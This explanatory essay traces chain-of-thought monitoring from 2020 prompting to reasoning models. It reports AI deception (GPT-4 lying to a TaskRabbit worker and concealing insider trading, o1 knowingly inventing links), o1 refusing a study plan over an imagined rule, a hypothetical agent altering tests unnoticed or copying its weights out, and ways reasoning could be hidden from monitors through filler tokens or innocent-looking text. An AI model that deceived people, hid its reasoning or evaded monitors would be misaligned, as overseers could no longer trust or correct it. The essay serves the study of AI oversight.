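A model that writes down the arrangement after each swap needs only enough layers for a single swap, and it can continue for as long as it has room to write. If a 60-layer model has to answer at once and uses one layer per swap, it can track only 60 swaps.

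That count underestimates what a model can compute silently, because there is a quicker method. A model can combine the last four swaps without knowing what the first four did. Whatever order the cups are in, swaps 5 to 8 move the contents of positions 2, 5, 1, 3 and 4 into positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Applying this rule to AEDCB, the arrangement after four swaps, gives EBADC. The model can combine the swaps in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on, so eight swaps take three rounds.

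Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models on this kind of task and examined their internal computations. The models had learned either the pairing method or a variant that first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. The researchers found no evidence that any model simulated the rearrangements one at a time across its layers.

Each round of pairing may take several layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives a construction that solves a broad class of problems, including this one, with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for an input of length n.

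| Swaps | Layers at one swap per layer | Rounds of pairing | Layers in the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 17 |
| 64 | 64 | 6 | 29 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 45 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 85 |

So with the right weights, a 60-layer model could track more than a thousand swaps without writing any of them down. The serial-depth argument still holds, but a model may be able to do many more steps than its number of layers suggests before it has to write anything down.

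Some chains appear to have no such shortcut. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, and repeating. For suitable choices of the fixed number, cryptographers assume that nobody can do n rounds in much less time than n squarings take, however many processors they use. Planning may also have no shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve a standard planning problem in which an agent chooses a sequence of actions in an uncertain world. They take this as a sign that a model would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass, which matters for monitoring because overseers particularly want to catch plans.

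### What the theorem proves

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of the argument in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path through them. The theorem is about transformers whose number of layers stays fixed as the input length, n, grows.

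Without a chain of thought, what a transformer can compute depends on how precisely it stores numbers. If each number has a constant number of bits, the transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰. This class contains the problems solvable by constant-depth circuits whose number of gates is polynomial in the input length n, with AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs. These circuits can't compute whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. With fixed-point numbers whose bit count grows in proportion to log n, the limit is the larger class TC⁰, whose circuits also have gates that output whether most of their inputs are 1.

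With T written steps, where T is polynomial in n, a constant-precision transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. In the paper's notation,

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1],

where log n refers to the length of the list of numbers at each position and 1 to constant precision. Since T can be any polynomial, this covers every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

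In the proof, the transformer evaluates the circuit one gate per token. For a circuit that computes "x₂ AND (NOT x₁)", with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the first token it writes is the value of the NOT gate, which is 1. To produce the next token, attention fetches that 1 and the value of x₂, and a later part of the layer combines them to give the answer, 1. Because the model writes down every gate's value and reads it back as input, it needs only a few layers, however deep the circuit is.

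A chain of thought has to be long enough to add much computational power. Li, Liu and colleagues show that, for an input of length n, about log n steps don't take a constant-precision transformer beyond AC⁰. Ten steps of one bit each, for example, allow only 1,024 possible traces, so a wide circuit could check them all at once and keep the consistent one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) had similarly found that a chain of logarithmic length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds power on sequential problems.

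In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects, such as the five cups, is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NC¹. If they are right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and the log-precision, fixed-point numbers described above can't track the cups through arbitrarily many rearrangements without writing, but it can if it writes n steps.

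Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions, while models that wrote the intermediate arrangements learned the task well. To check whether the arrangements helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict the same arrangements without feeding them back in as text. These models did much worse.

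The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, possibly different ones for each input length, but not that training will find them. It applies to the transformer architecture, which dates from 2017, so written steps could already have carried computation in GPT-3, long before reasoning models. When chain-of-thought monitoring could first have worked also depends on whether early models actually used what they wrote, which is an empirical question.

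Models may lose track even when they can write out their steps. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), ten models each tried to follow five documents describing 1,000 room swaps. Three models got all five documents right by reasoning alone, and five models got at most one right.

### Why the tokens might be readable

The serial-depth argument shows that on long enough problems, information the model needs passes through its tokens, but not that a person could understand those tokens. For example, a model could in principle use "Tuesday" to mean that the third cup had moved.

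The main reason to expect otherwise is what Korbak and colleagues call the natural-language prior. Models first learn by predicting large amounts of human writing. If a document says that a refund comes to £12, later sentences usually depend on that figure, so a model predicts them better if it treats the words as a human reader would. When the model later writes its own reasoning, it starts with these habits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the prior to remain strong as long as other training pressures are weak by comparison. They judged that this was still true of the reasoning models of early 2026, but warned that much more reinforcement learning could change it.

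When measuring depth, Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as breaks in the opaque computation if the model originally learned them from human-understandable material and nobody has since added new kinds of token or repurposed the old ones. By this definition, a model's depth would stay the same even if its trace turned into gibberish during reinforcement learning. They chose the definition so that developers could work out a model's depth before training it, and they recommend measuring monitorability separately.

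Researchers can test whether a trace is readable by replacing it with a paraphrase that means the same to a human. If the model then does worse, the original wording may have carried something the reader missed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that unfamiliar phrasing alone can also confuse a model, so researchers may need to train it briefly on both kinds of trace first. They also note that a transformer could in theory hide computation undetectably in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that training a model to do this would eventually succeed.

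A readable intermediate result may still explain very little. Text diffusion models, for example, produce a whole draft at once and then revise it repeatedly. If the answer changes from 8 in one draft to 7 in the next, a reader can see that the model changed its guess but not why. Chains of thought tend to be more informative because they imitate the way people write out reasons, and the serial-depth argument doesn't account for this imitation.

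Korbak and colleagues combine the two ideas in what they call the externalized reasoning property. On hard enough tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand that reasoning. The first claim follows from the architecture, while the second is an observation about how training has turned out so far.

### Dots in place of reasoning

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested whether tokens could help a model even if they contained no reasoning, by replacing the chain of thought with a row of dots, known as filler tokens.

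In one of their tasks, 3SUM, the model gets a list of number tuples and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. If the tuples are A = (0, 5), B = (7, 5), C = (2, 2) and D = (1, 3), the answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to 10 in both places. To solve this with dots, a model can use the position of each dot to add a different pair, such as B + C = (9, 7), then check in the next layer whether some third tuple completes each sum. A human reader sees only the dots, because the sums exist only in the model's activations.

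A small transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters solved lists of 12 tuples with 100% accuracy when it had filler dots before its answer. Without the dots, models reached only 66%, close to chance, even after five times as many training steps. On a second task, which required decoding disguised inputs and then matching pairs, accuracy was 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a real chain of thought.

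To confirm that the model was using the dots for computation, the researchers gave a trained model fewer dots and retrained only its last attention layer. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original dots.

Models trained only on sequences with dots did no better than models without them. To learn to use the dots, they also needed to see worked solutions made up of steps that a model could do in parallel. When each step depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, what the models learned didn't transfer to the dots in eight of nine runs.

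Filler tokens also can't do everything that a chain of thought can. The dots are the same whatever the model computes, so they can't carry a result from a late layer back to the first. They let a model do more work in parallel without lengthening the chain of dependent steps. A transformer with polynomially many dots stays within TC⁰. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) argues that blank tokens still add computing power at constant depth.

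A monitor could miss misbehaviour if harmless prose played the same role as the dots. For example, a coding agent might write a bland summary of its task while silently comparing 40 tests to see which ones it could change unnoticed. This search is wide, but few of its steps depend on earlier ones. A plan with thousands of steps, each depending on the last and with no shortcut, would be much harder to hide this way.

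In 2024, Pfau and colleagues wrote that commercial models got no benefit from filler on common tests, citing results for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. But *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler raised the accuracy of two large open models on a task called 2-fact addition. DeepSeek V3 rose from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots, and Kimi K2 rose from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 counting tokens. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, which fits the architecture, because positions before the question can't use anything in it. The gains are modest and come from artificial tasks, but they show that large models can now do some useful computation while processing meaningless text.

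### Needing to write and tending to write

Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning to do a task depends on both the model and the task. A model with more layers or better shortcuts may do internally what an earlier model had to write out. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become able to do more in their activations. Researchers can track this by measuring the difficulty of the tasks a model can do without written reasoning.

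The billing agent from the first section probably didn't need to write down its plan to cheat, because replacing three expected values with whatever the code returns takes very few dependent steps. It wrote the plan because it tended to think out loud, so a monitor that catches it is relying on propensity. The case for necessity is stronger for an agent that secretly copies its own weights out of a company's servers, because it might have to plan over days, keep track of what it had altered and adjust when something went wrong.

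A model's tendency to think out loud can weaken. A developer who penalises long traces may teach a model to leave out steps, and a model that learns someone is reading may write less. An innocent-looking trace on an easy task is only weak evidence that the model is safe, since the model could have done any bad reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how much of the method's early success came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their tendency to do so.

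Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that monitors can miss what influenced a model's answer even when the model couldn't have reached that answer without its chain of thought. The reasoning that a model has to write may not be the part that reveals misbehaviour.

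## Did the prompted scratchpads of 2020 to 2023 show what models were doing?

Language models could write out useful steps about four years before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, but only when someone prompted or specially trained them to. By 2023 researchers were testing whether the steps explained the answers. Their results show what a monitor would have had to work with at the time. We can't use the scores to judge how faithful a current trace is, because the models were far weaker than today's and hadn't gone through the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

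### How users got GPT-3 to show its working

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, many people first tried it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on the model. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, dates the discovery of step-by-step prompting to July of that year. GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems when users asked only for the answer, but it could solve them when users wrote a scene in which the player talked a character through the problem. Branwen isn't a neutral source, because he had publicised the trick himself, but *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) also credits users' experiments from 2020.

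In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020), Zachary Robertson got GPT-3 to add up a list. He first had it split the job into steps, then ran two copies, one to pick out the first item and one to keep a running total. GPT-3 explained the first step wrongly, recovered after another prompt, and still struggled with large sums. A commenter warned that in such demonstrations the human can solve much of the problem through their prompts, though he saw only a little of that here. Another commenter pasted in a similar question and got a much worse answer. A dialogue that a person steers like this is a poor record of how a model reasons, because the person supplies some of the reasoning.

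Reynolds and McDonell wanted to do without the human guide. They reasoned that a model that has to answer in its first token has only one forward pass to work the answer out. So they ended their prompts with phrases such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." One prompt defined f(x) as x times x and asked for f(f(3)). GPT-3 multiplied 3 × 3 × 3 and got 27. It then correctly wrote that f(3) is 9, but still gave 27 as the answer. The right answer is 9 × 9 = 81, and anyone reading the steps can see where the model went wrong.

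They gave no success rates for these prompts, and they wanted better answers rather than oversight. But they noticed a problem that matters for oversight. They warned that if a model commits to a verdict too early, whatever it writes afterwards only rationalises that verdict.

### From scratchpads to "Let's think step by step"

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results into what they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, for example, the model would write that 9 + 7 gives a 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one improved steadily as model size increased.

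Prompting worked too, though less well. Nye and colleagues showed a model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) four worked examples of evaluating a polynomial. It then got 20.1% of new problems right with a scratchpad and 8.8% without. They also read the scratchpads to find common errors, and changed the format to prevent them. This was an early case of people reading a trace to learn what had gone wrong, though an easy one because they already knew what each line should contain.

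Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the name "chain of thought" in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples, written in ordinary sentences, in the prompt. This raised the score of Google's largest model, PaLM, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and just added "Let's think step by step." This raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. Adding "Don't think. Just feel." instead gave 18.8%. "Let's think step by step" didn't help with common-sense questions, and the score on one test fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that toy cars are in children's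 rooms and children's rooms are in houses, and chose "house". The expected answer was "child's room". The reasoning is easy to follow, and one can see why the model preferred the wrong option.

Wei and colleagues thought the written steps offered an "interpretable window" into how a model might have reached its answer, though they added that fully describing the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They had some evidence that the steps mattered. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning. Writing dots in place of the steps didn't improve its answers either.

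"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports a manual check of 100 traces from a model called LaMDA. Of 50 that ended in the right answer, 48 were logically and mathematically sound. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 23 were almost right and 27 had major errors. These results were encouraging about the quality of the reasoning, but they couldn't settle whether the model had relied on it, because a model that already knew the answer could also write a sound derivation.

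### Only the largest models benefited

Chain-of-thought prompting improved results only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues found that smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains and did worse than when they answered directly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts the threshold at about 10²³ arithmetic operations during training. Kojima and colleagues found the same pattern when the prompts contained no worked examples.

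Branwen's explanation is that a small model makes too many mistakes per step for the extra writing to help. If a problem takes five steps and one mistake spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get all five right about 59% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about 95% of the time.

The size threshold applied to prompting, and training could get around it on narrow tasks. Nye and colleagues trained models with at most a billion parameters to do addition. But an overseer can't learn anything about a model's intentions from carry digits in a fixed format. Monitoring free-form reasoning in 2021 or 2022 required one of the few very large models, because a smaller one would have written readable English without reasoning competently.

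### Planting a reason and looking for it in the explanation

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested the explanations by adding a cue to the prompt that shouldn't have affected the model's answer. In one version, they included several worked multiple-choice questions, with the options ordered so that the correct answer was always (A), and then asked a new question with a different correct answer. If the model switched to (A), the pattern had influenced it, and they could check whether its explanation mentioned the pattern.

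The models' explanations didn't mention the planted bias. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* summarises the experiment as showing that the models gave answers that fitted the bias and justified them on other grounds. In an invented example, a model might choose (A) on a question about a football match and explain that the player named in (A) is known for long passes. A reader who knew little about football would find nothing wrong. Similarly, the shoppers explained their choice of stockings without mentioning position.

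Turpin and colleagues designed the prompts to mislead, so the experiment doesn't measure how often explanations omit the real influence in ordinary use. But it shows that an overseer can't rule out an influence just because it is missing from the trace. Removing the suspected influence and asking again is a more reliable check, but the overseer must first guess what the influence is. Anthropic later adapted the design to reasoning models by adding hints about the answer to their prompts.

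### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the steps

Lanham and her colleagues at Anthropic left the question alone and changed the reasoning. They used a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 traces for each question. The traces were short, with an average of four sentences. The researchers then tried four interventions:

- They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
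- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They had a model reword the beginning of the trace without seeing the question, and let the original model finish it.
- They replaced the whole trace with rows of dots.

One question said that 30% of a fictional population own a television and that 24% of the television owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in the model's written reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the answer options, and chose 4.67%. The model followed the altered text even though the correct figure was still in the question.

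To summarise the first two interventions, the researchers plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the original trace it had seen. They used the area above the curve as a score. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and a higher score means it depended more on the written steps.

| Test | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
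|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
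| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tests. Accuracy is a poor guide to how often the answer changes. On LogiQA, writing out the reasoning barely improved the score but changed many answers, some for the better and some for the worse.

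The low scores are partly due to easy questions. If a model scores 96% on ARC Easy both with and without a trace, it must answer at least 92% of the questions correctly both times, so at most 8% of its answers can change. The test can't distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one whose reasoning confirms what it would have said anyway. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that reasoning written after the model has in effect settled on an answer can still be faithful, but they saw no strong reason to assume that it was.

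The other two interventions gave reassuring results. Dots didn't improve accuracy, so the model didn't seem to benefit from silent computation on the extra tokens. Rewording the trace barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on a code in the choice of words.

The researchers also measured how often models of different sizes changed their answers when they had a full trace rather than none. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On sums, where the researchers could control the difficulty, larger models again relied less on their written steps, and every model relied on them less when the sums were easier. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that the finding about size came from a single family of proprietary models.

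Together with Wei and colleagues' results, this means that prompted traces were both competent and necessary only in a fairly narrow range, where the model was large enough to reason well in writing and the task was too hard for it to do without writing out its reasoning. As models improved, that range moved towards harder tasks. This fits the serial-depth argument, although most of these questions were probably too short to approach the limit of what a large model could compute in one pass.

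Each of the four interventions could have missed the omission that Turpin and colleagues found. Suppose the pattern of (A)s leads a model to write an argument for (A), and the model then bases its answer on that argument. Corrupting the argument would change the answer, so the trace would pass the test even though it leaves out why the model argued for (A). Lanham and colleagues said they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning, so they couldn't say whether they had tested for every way a trace might mislead.

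### Why a prompted trace is like any other answer

Korbak and colleagues blame the weakness of prompted reasoning on the pressure to look helpful and harmless, which shapes all of an assistant's output. That pressure comes mainly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. "I chose (A) because the last few answers were (A)" would look foolish to someone rating responses, and "I will mislead this customer" would look worse, so a sensible explanation scores better whether or not it's true. Lanham and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that RLHF might encourage a model to disguise reasoning that raters would dislike.

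This explanation fits the assistants of 2022 and 2023 better than the GPT-3 of 2020, which hadn't gone through RLHF. That model had learned only to continue text, and Reynolds and McDonell described its output as covering the ways any person might continue a prompt. If a user sets up a scene with a patient mathematics teacher, the model writes what such a teacher might say. The words may help it reach the right answer, but they are written for a character, so they are weak evidence of anything like the model's own aims.

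It's also unclear how much RLHF contributed to the measured unfaithfulness. Lanham and colleagues tested only RLHF-trained models. They thought a model without RLHF might rely more on its written steps, because its training had taught it to produce plausible continuations, but they left this for others to test.

### Two deceptions with the reasons written down

Despite these problems, some prompted traces did contain information an overseer would want. The best-known example comes from early 2023, when ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, examined GPT-4 before its release. In one exercise, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, and the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot.

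The testers had told GPT-4 to reason out loud. It wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Then it told the worker that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI published the exchange with GPT-4's release in March 2023.

Without the trace, the people overseeing the test would still have known that GPT-4's claim to be a person with poor eyesight was false, but they could have put it down to imitation. People who hire help with a CAPTCHA sometimes have trouble seeing, and a model that continues text might give that answer without aiming to deceive. The trace made this explanation much less likely because it showed a decision to conceal before the lie.

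Later that year, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, published a simulation in which GPT-4 traded shares for an invented company under pressure to improve its results. GPT-4 received a tip about a merger that wasn't yet public, and its manager had made clear that insider trading was not acceptable. The model could reason in a scratchpad that it was told was private. In many runs it bought the shares, then told the manager that it had acted on market trends. The scratchpad contained the real reason and the decision to keep it from the manager.

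Here the trace revealed deception in a report that might otherwise have looked routine. A monitor with the full record would also have seen the tip and the purchase, and could have become suspicious without reading any reasoning. When Apollo's researchers removed the scratchpad, GPT-4 still sometimes made the trade and hid its reason. The model could deceive this way without writing down a plan, so a monitor that caught it through the trace would have relied on the model's tendency to write its reasoning out.

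### What a monitor could have done with this

An automated reader would probably have flagged both traces, since each contained a plain English statement of the intention to deceive. Even earlier observations hinted that a language model could do the reading. Robertson remarked in 2020 that criticising seemed much easier for GPT-3 than generating, and he hoped to use copies of it to check output. Reynolds and McDonell found GPT-3 much more reliable at noticing errors in a passage than at writing one without errors. But these were informal impressions about mistakes and oddities, not tests of whether GPT-3 could recognise a deceptive plan.

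We also can't estimate a monitor's catch rate from two cases. Estimating it would have required running the monitor on many transcripts, including some where the model misbehaved without writing anything incriminating, and on honest runs to count false alarms. The testers had designed both situations to see whether deception would occur. Most people in 2023 used language models to answer questions and draft text, so a monitor would have had little to catch.

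The faithfulness experiments can't supply the missing rate either. Korbak and colleagues note that such tests typically use simple question answering. A model can follow a pattern of (A)s without planning, but it has more occasion to write down a plan when it deceives someone over several messages. A model that doesn't mention the pattern might therefore still write down a plan to deceive its manager.

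An incriminating line in a model's scratchpad in 2023 would have been well worth investigating, but finding none would have offered little reassurance. The model might have skipped the reasoning, left out what actually influenced its answer, or written what its raters liked to read.

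## What changed when models were trained to reason?

Training models to reason reduced two weaknesses of the reasoning that earlier models wrote when prompted. Those models often hadn't needed to write out their reasoning, and they had learned to sound respectable. Developers now rewarded models for solving hard problems after writing at length, and mostly didn't grade the writing itself. OpenAI had already tried a chain-of-thought monitor on its first reasoning model, o1-preview, by the time it released the model. Reasoning models were also better at reporting what had influenced their answers, but how much better depends heavily on the test.

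### Sixteen attempts at each problem

OpenAI described o1's training only in outline. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of its own model in DeepSeek-AI (2025), *DeepSeek-R1*. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, like this:

1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a competition mathematics question, and an instruction to reason before answering.
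2. It writes 16 separate attempts, each with its own chain of thought.
3. A program checks each final answer by comparing it with the known result or, for code, by running tests. It also gives credit for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but ignores what the reasoning contains.
4. The training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the 16. Every token in the better attempts becomes more likely, and every token in the worse ones less likely.

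The comparison in the last step is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the same 16 attempts. Suppose four attempts are right and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, it scores about 3.9, so a rare success changes the model more. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the problem.

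DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on AIME, an exam for top high school mathematics students in the US, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Using its most common answer from 16 tries at each question raised the score to 86.7%.

The model's traces grew steadily to hundreds or thousands of tokens, though nobody had told it to write more. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped, which suggests that some problems had needed longer traces. The model also began to check its work and change course. On one equation with nested square roots, it squared both sides, rearranged the result, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and started again. Such traces give a monitor far more to read than the four-sentence ones that Lanham and colleagues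 tested in 2023.

### Why the trace can be franker than the answer

In this procedure, the trace affects the reward only through the answer it leads to. Two attempts that reach the same right answer earn the same reward, even if one trace is polite and the other contains a plan that training would punish if it appeared in the answer.

This freedom was largely a by-product. DeepSeek left the reasoning ungraded because it wanted the model to find strategies that human examples might not contain, and because it had seen models learn to exploit the neural networks that would have done the grading. Its explanation didn't mention monitoring.

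Even when training doesn't grade the trace, the trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* points out that this kind of training rewards a correct answer whether or not the answer depends on the trace. A model could settle on an answer first, write a justification afterward, and still earn the full reward.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, suggest one reason why a model might still admit that a hint influenced it. If a prompt mentions that a professor favours option C, writing this down lets the model weigh it against its own working, which may help it get more answers right. They also looked at whether the reward models that developers use to train ordinary assistants discourage such admissions. They had no access to the real reward models, so they used GPT-4o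 to score pairs of responses in which a model had followed the professor. One response in each pair admitted this and the other gave an invented reason. GPT-4o strongly favoured the invented reasons. In the pair that Chua and Evans print, it gave the honest response 0 and the other one 9. A rater can't see that the model has changed its answer, so the admission can look like confusion. This evidence is indirect, since real reward models may score the responses differently.

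The finished model, R1, was trained to reason more readably than R1-Zero, whose reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to follow. DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered performance. Near the end of training, a safety model also graded the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmlessness, while the helpfulness grader saw only the closing summary. Tests of R1 therefore examine reasoning that DeepSeek mostly, but not entirely, left alone.

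### What OpenAI did with o1's trace

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and showed users only a model-written summary of its reasoning. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the full trace as reasons for hiding it. OpenAI wrote that it might in future want to check the trace for signs that the model was manipulating the user, assuming the trace was faithful and legible. For this to work, it said, the model needed "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form", so OpenAI couldn't train the trace to follow company policies or please users. It also didn't want users to see a trace without that training.

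These reasons support each other, because a company that publishes a trace soon wants to tidy it. They also suit a company with competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each one influenced the decision. The announcement also seems inconsistent. In it, OpenAI says it taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, which it calls integrating its policies into the chain of thought. Perhaps OpenAI taught the model to recall the rules without penalising traces that broke them, but the announcement doesn't explain the difference.

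OpenAI had already used a CoT monitor on a reasoning model by the day it released its first one, so monitoring was less of a future plan than the announcement implied. The system card, a safety report released with the model, describes what OpenAI (2024) called a rudimentary monitor for deception. The monitor was GPT-4o, prompted to look for cases where o1-preview knowingly gave users false information or left out something crucial. It read both the trace and the final answer. OpenAI first tried it on a small set of deceptive and honest responses, where it was right 92% of the time, and then ran it on 102,443 responses to synthetic prompts. OpenAI used it only to study responses, not to block anything.

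The monitor flagged 811 responses, or 0.79%. OpenAI grouped them by the reasons the monitor gave:

| Category | Responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| False information, with signs in the trace that the model knew | 389 | 0.38% |
| False information, apparently by mistake | 183 | 0.18% |
| Answers more confident than the trace | 18 | 0.02% |
| Other, mostly harmless | 221 | 0.22% |

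In one case from the first group, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. The model noted in its trace that it couldn't retrieve real web addresses and so should "format plausible ones". It then listed recipes with links that didn't exist. The answer alone would have looked like an ordinary error, but the trace shows that the model had registered the problem before it made up the links. OpenAI found no case where the model deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request.

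Only the first and third groups involve an answer that conflicts with the model's trace. They make up 407 of the 811 flags, so about half of the flags were real in that sense. OpenAI didn't publish the share of deceptive responses the monitor caught, and it is hard to infer from the monitor's 92% accuracy. The monitor can't have wrongly flagged 8% of honest responses, because that would have produced more than 8,000 flags. Either most of its mistakes on the small test set were missed deceptions, or that set contained harder cases.

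When the full version of o1 came out in December, OpenAI (2024) reported the same kind of check on the same number of responses. The monitor flagged 180, or 0.17%. In half of these, the model had imagined a rule and withheld something because of it. For example, it refused to help with a study plan for a university application after reasoning that this would be a kind of academic "doping". Cases of knowingly false information fell from 389 to 43. The new model may have made things up less often, or its trace may have shown it less often, and we can't tell which from the count.

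OpenAI itself wrote in both cards that the traces might not be fully legible and faithful "in the future or even now".

### Do reasoning models admit to using a hint?

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted a cue and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it, a method that became the standard test. Chua and Evans used it to compare three reasoning models with ordinary ones. They asked each model a question, asked it again with a cue added, and kept the cases where the answer switched to the one the cue suggested. A judge model then decided whether the trace acknowledged the cue's influence on the answer, and merely repeating the cue didn't count.

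| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this option | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square marks this option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument supports this option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| The model seems to have chosen this option already | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base as R1, mentioned the professor only 7% of the time. This is the closest available comparison between a model trained to reason and one that wasn't, and the gap is large. But all the models did poorly in the last row, where almost none mentioned changing an answer because a user had asked, "Are you sure?"

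Some traces that don't mention the cue may have left nothing out. Models switched answers by chance about 1% to 5% of the time, compared with 10% to 30% when given a cue. If 10% of answers switch with a cue and 2% would switch by chance, up to a fifth of the switches may have nothing to do with the cue, and the traces for those switches have no influence to report.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported a less encouraging result a few months later in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including a professor's opinion, a visual pattern and an answer supposedly obtained without permission. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful traces, which left out the hint,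 were longer than faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. More outcome-based reinforcement learning improved faithfulness a little at first, but the gains levelled off.

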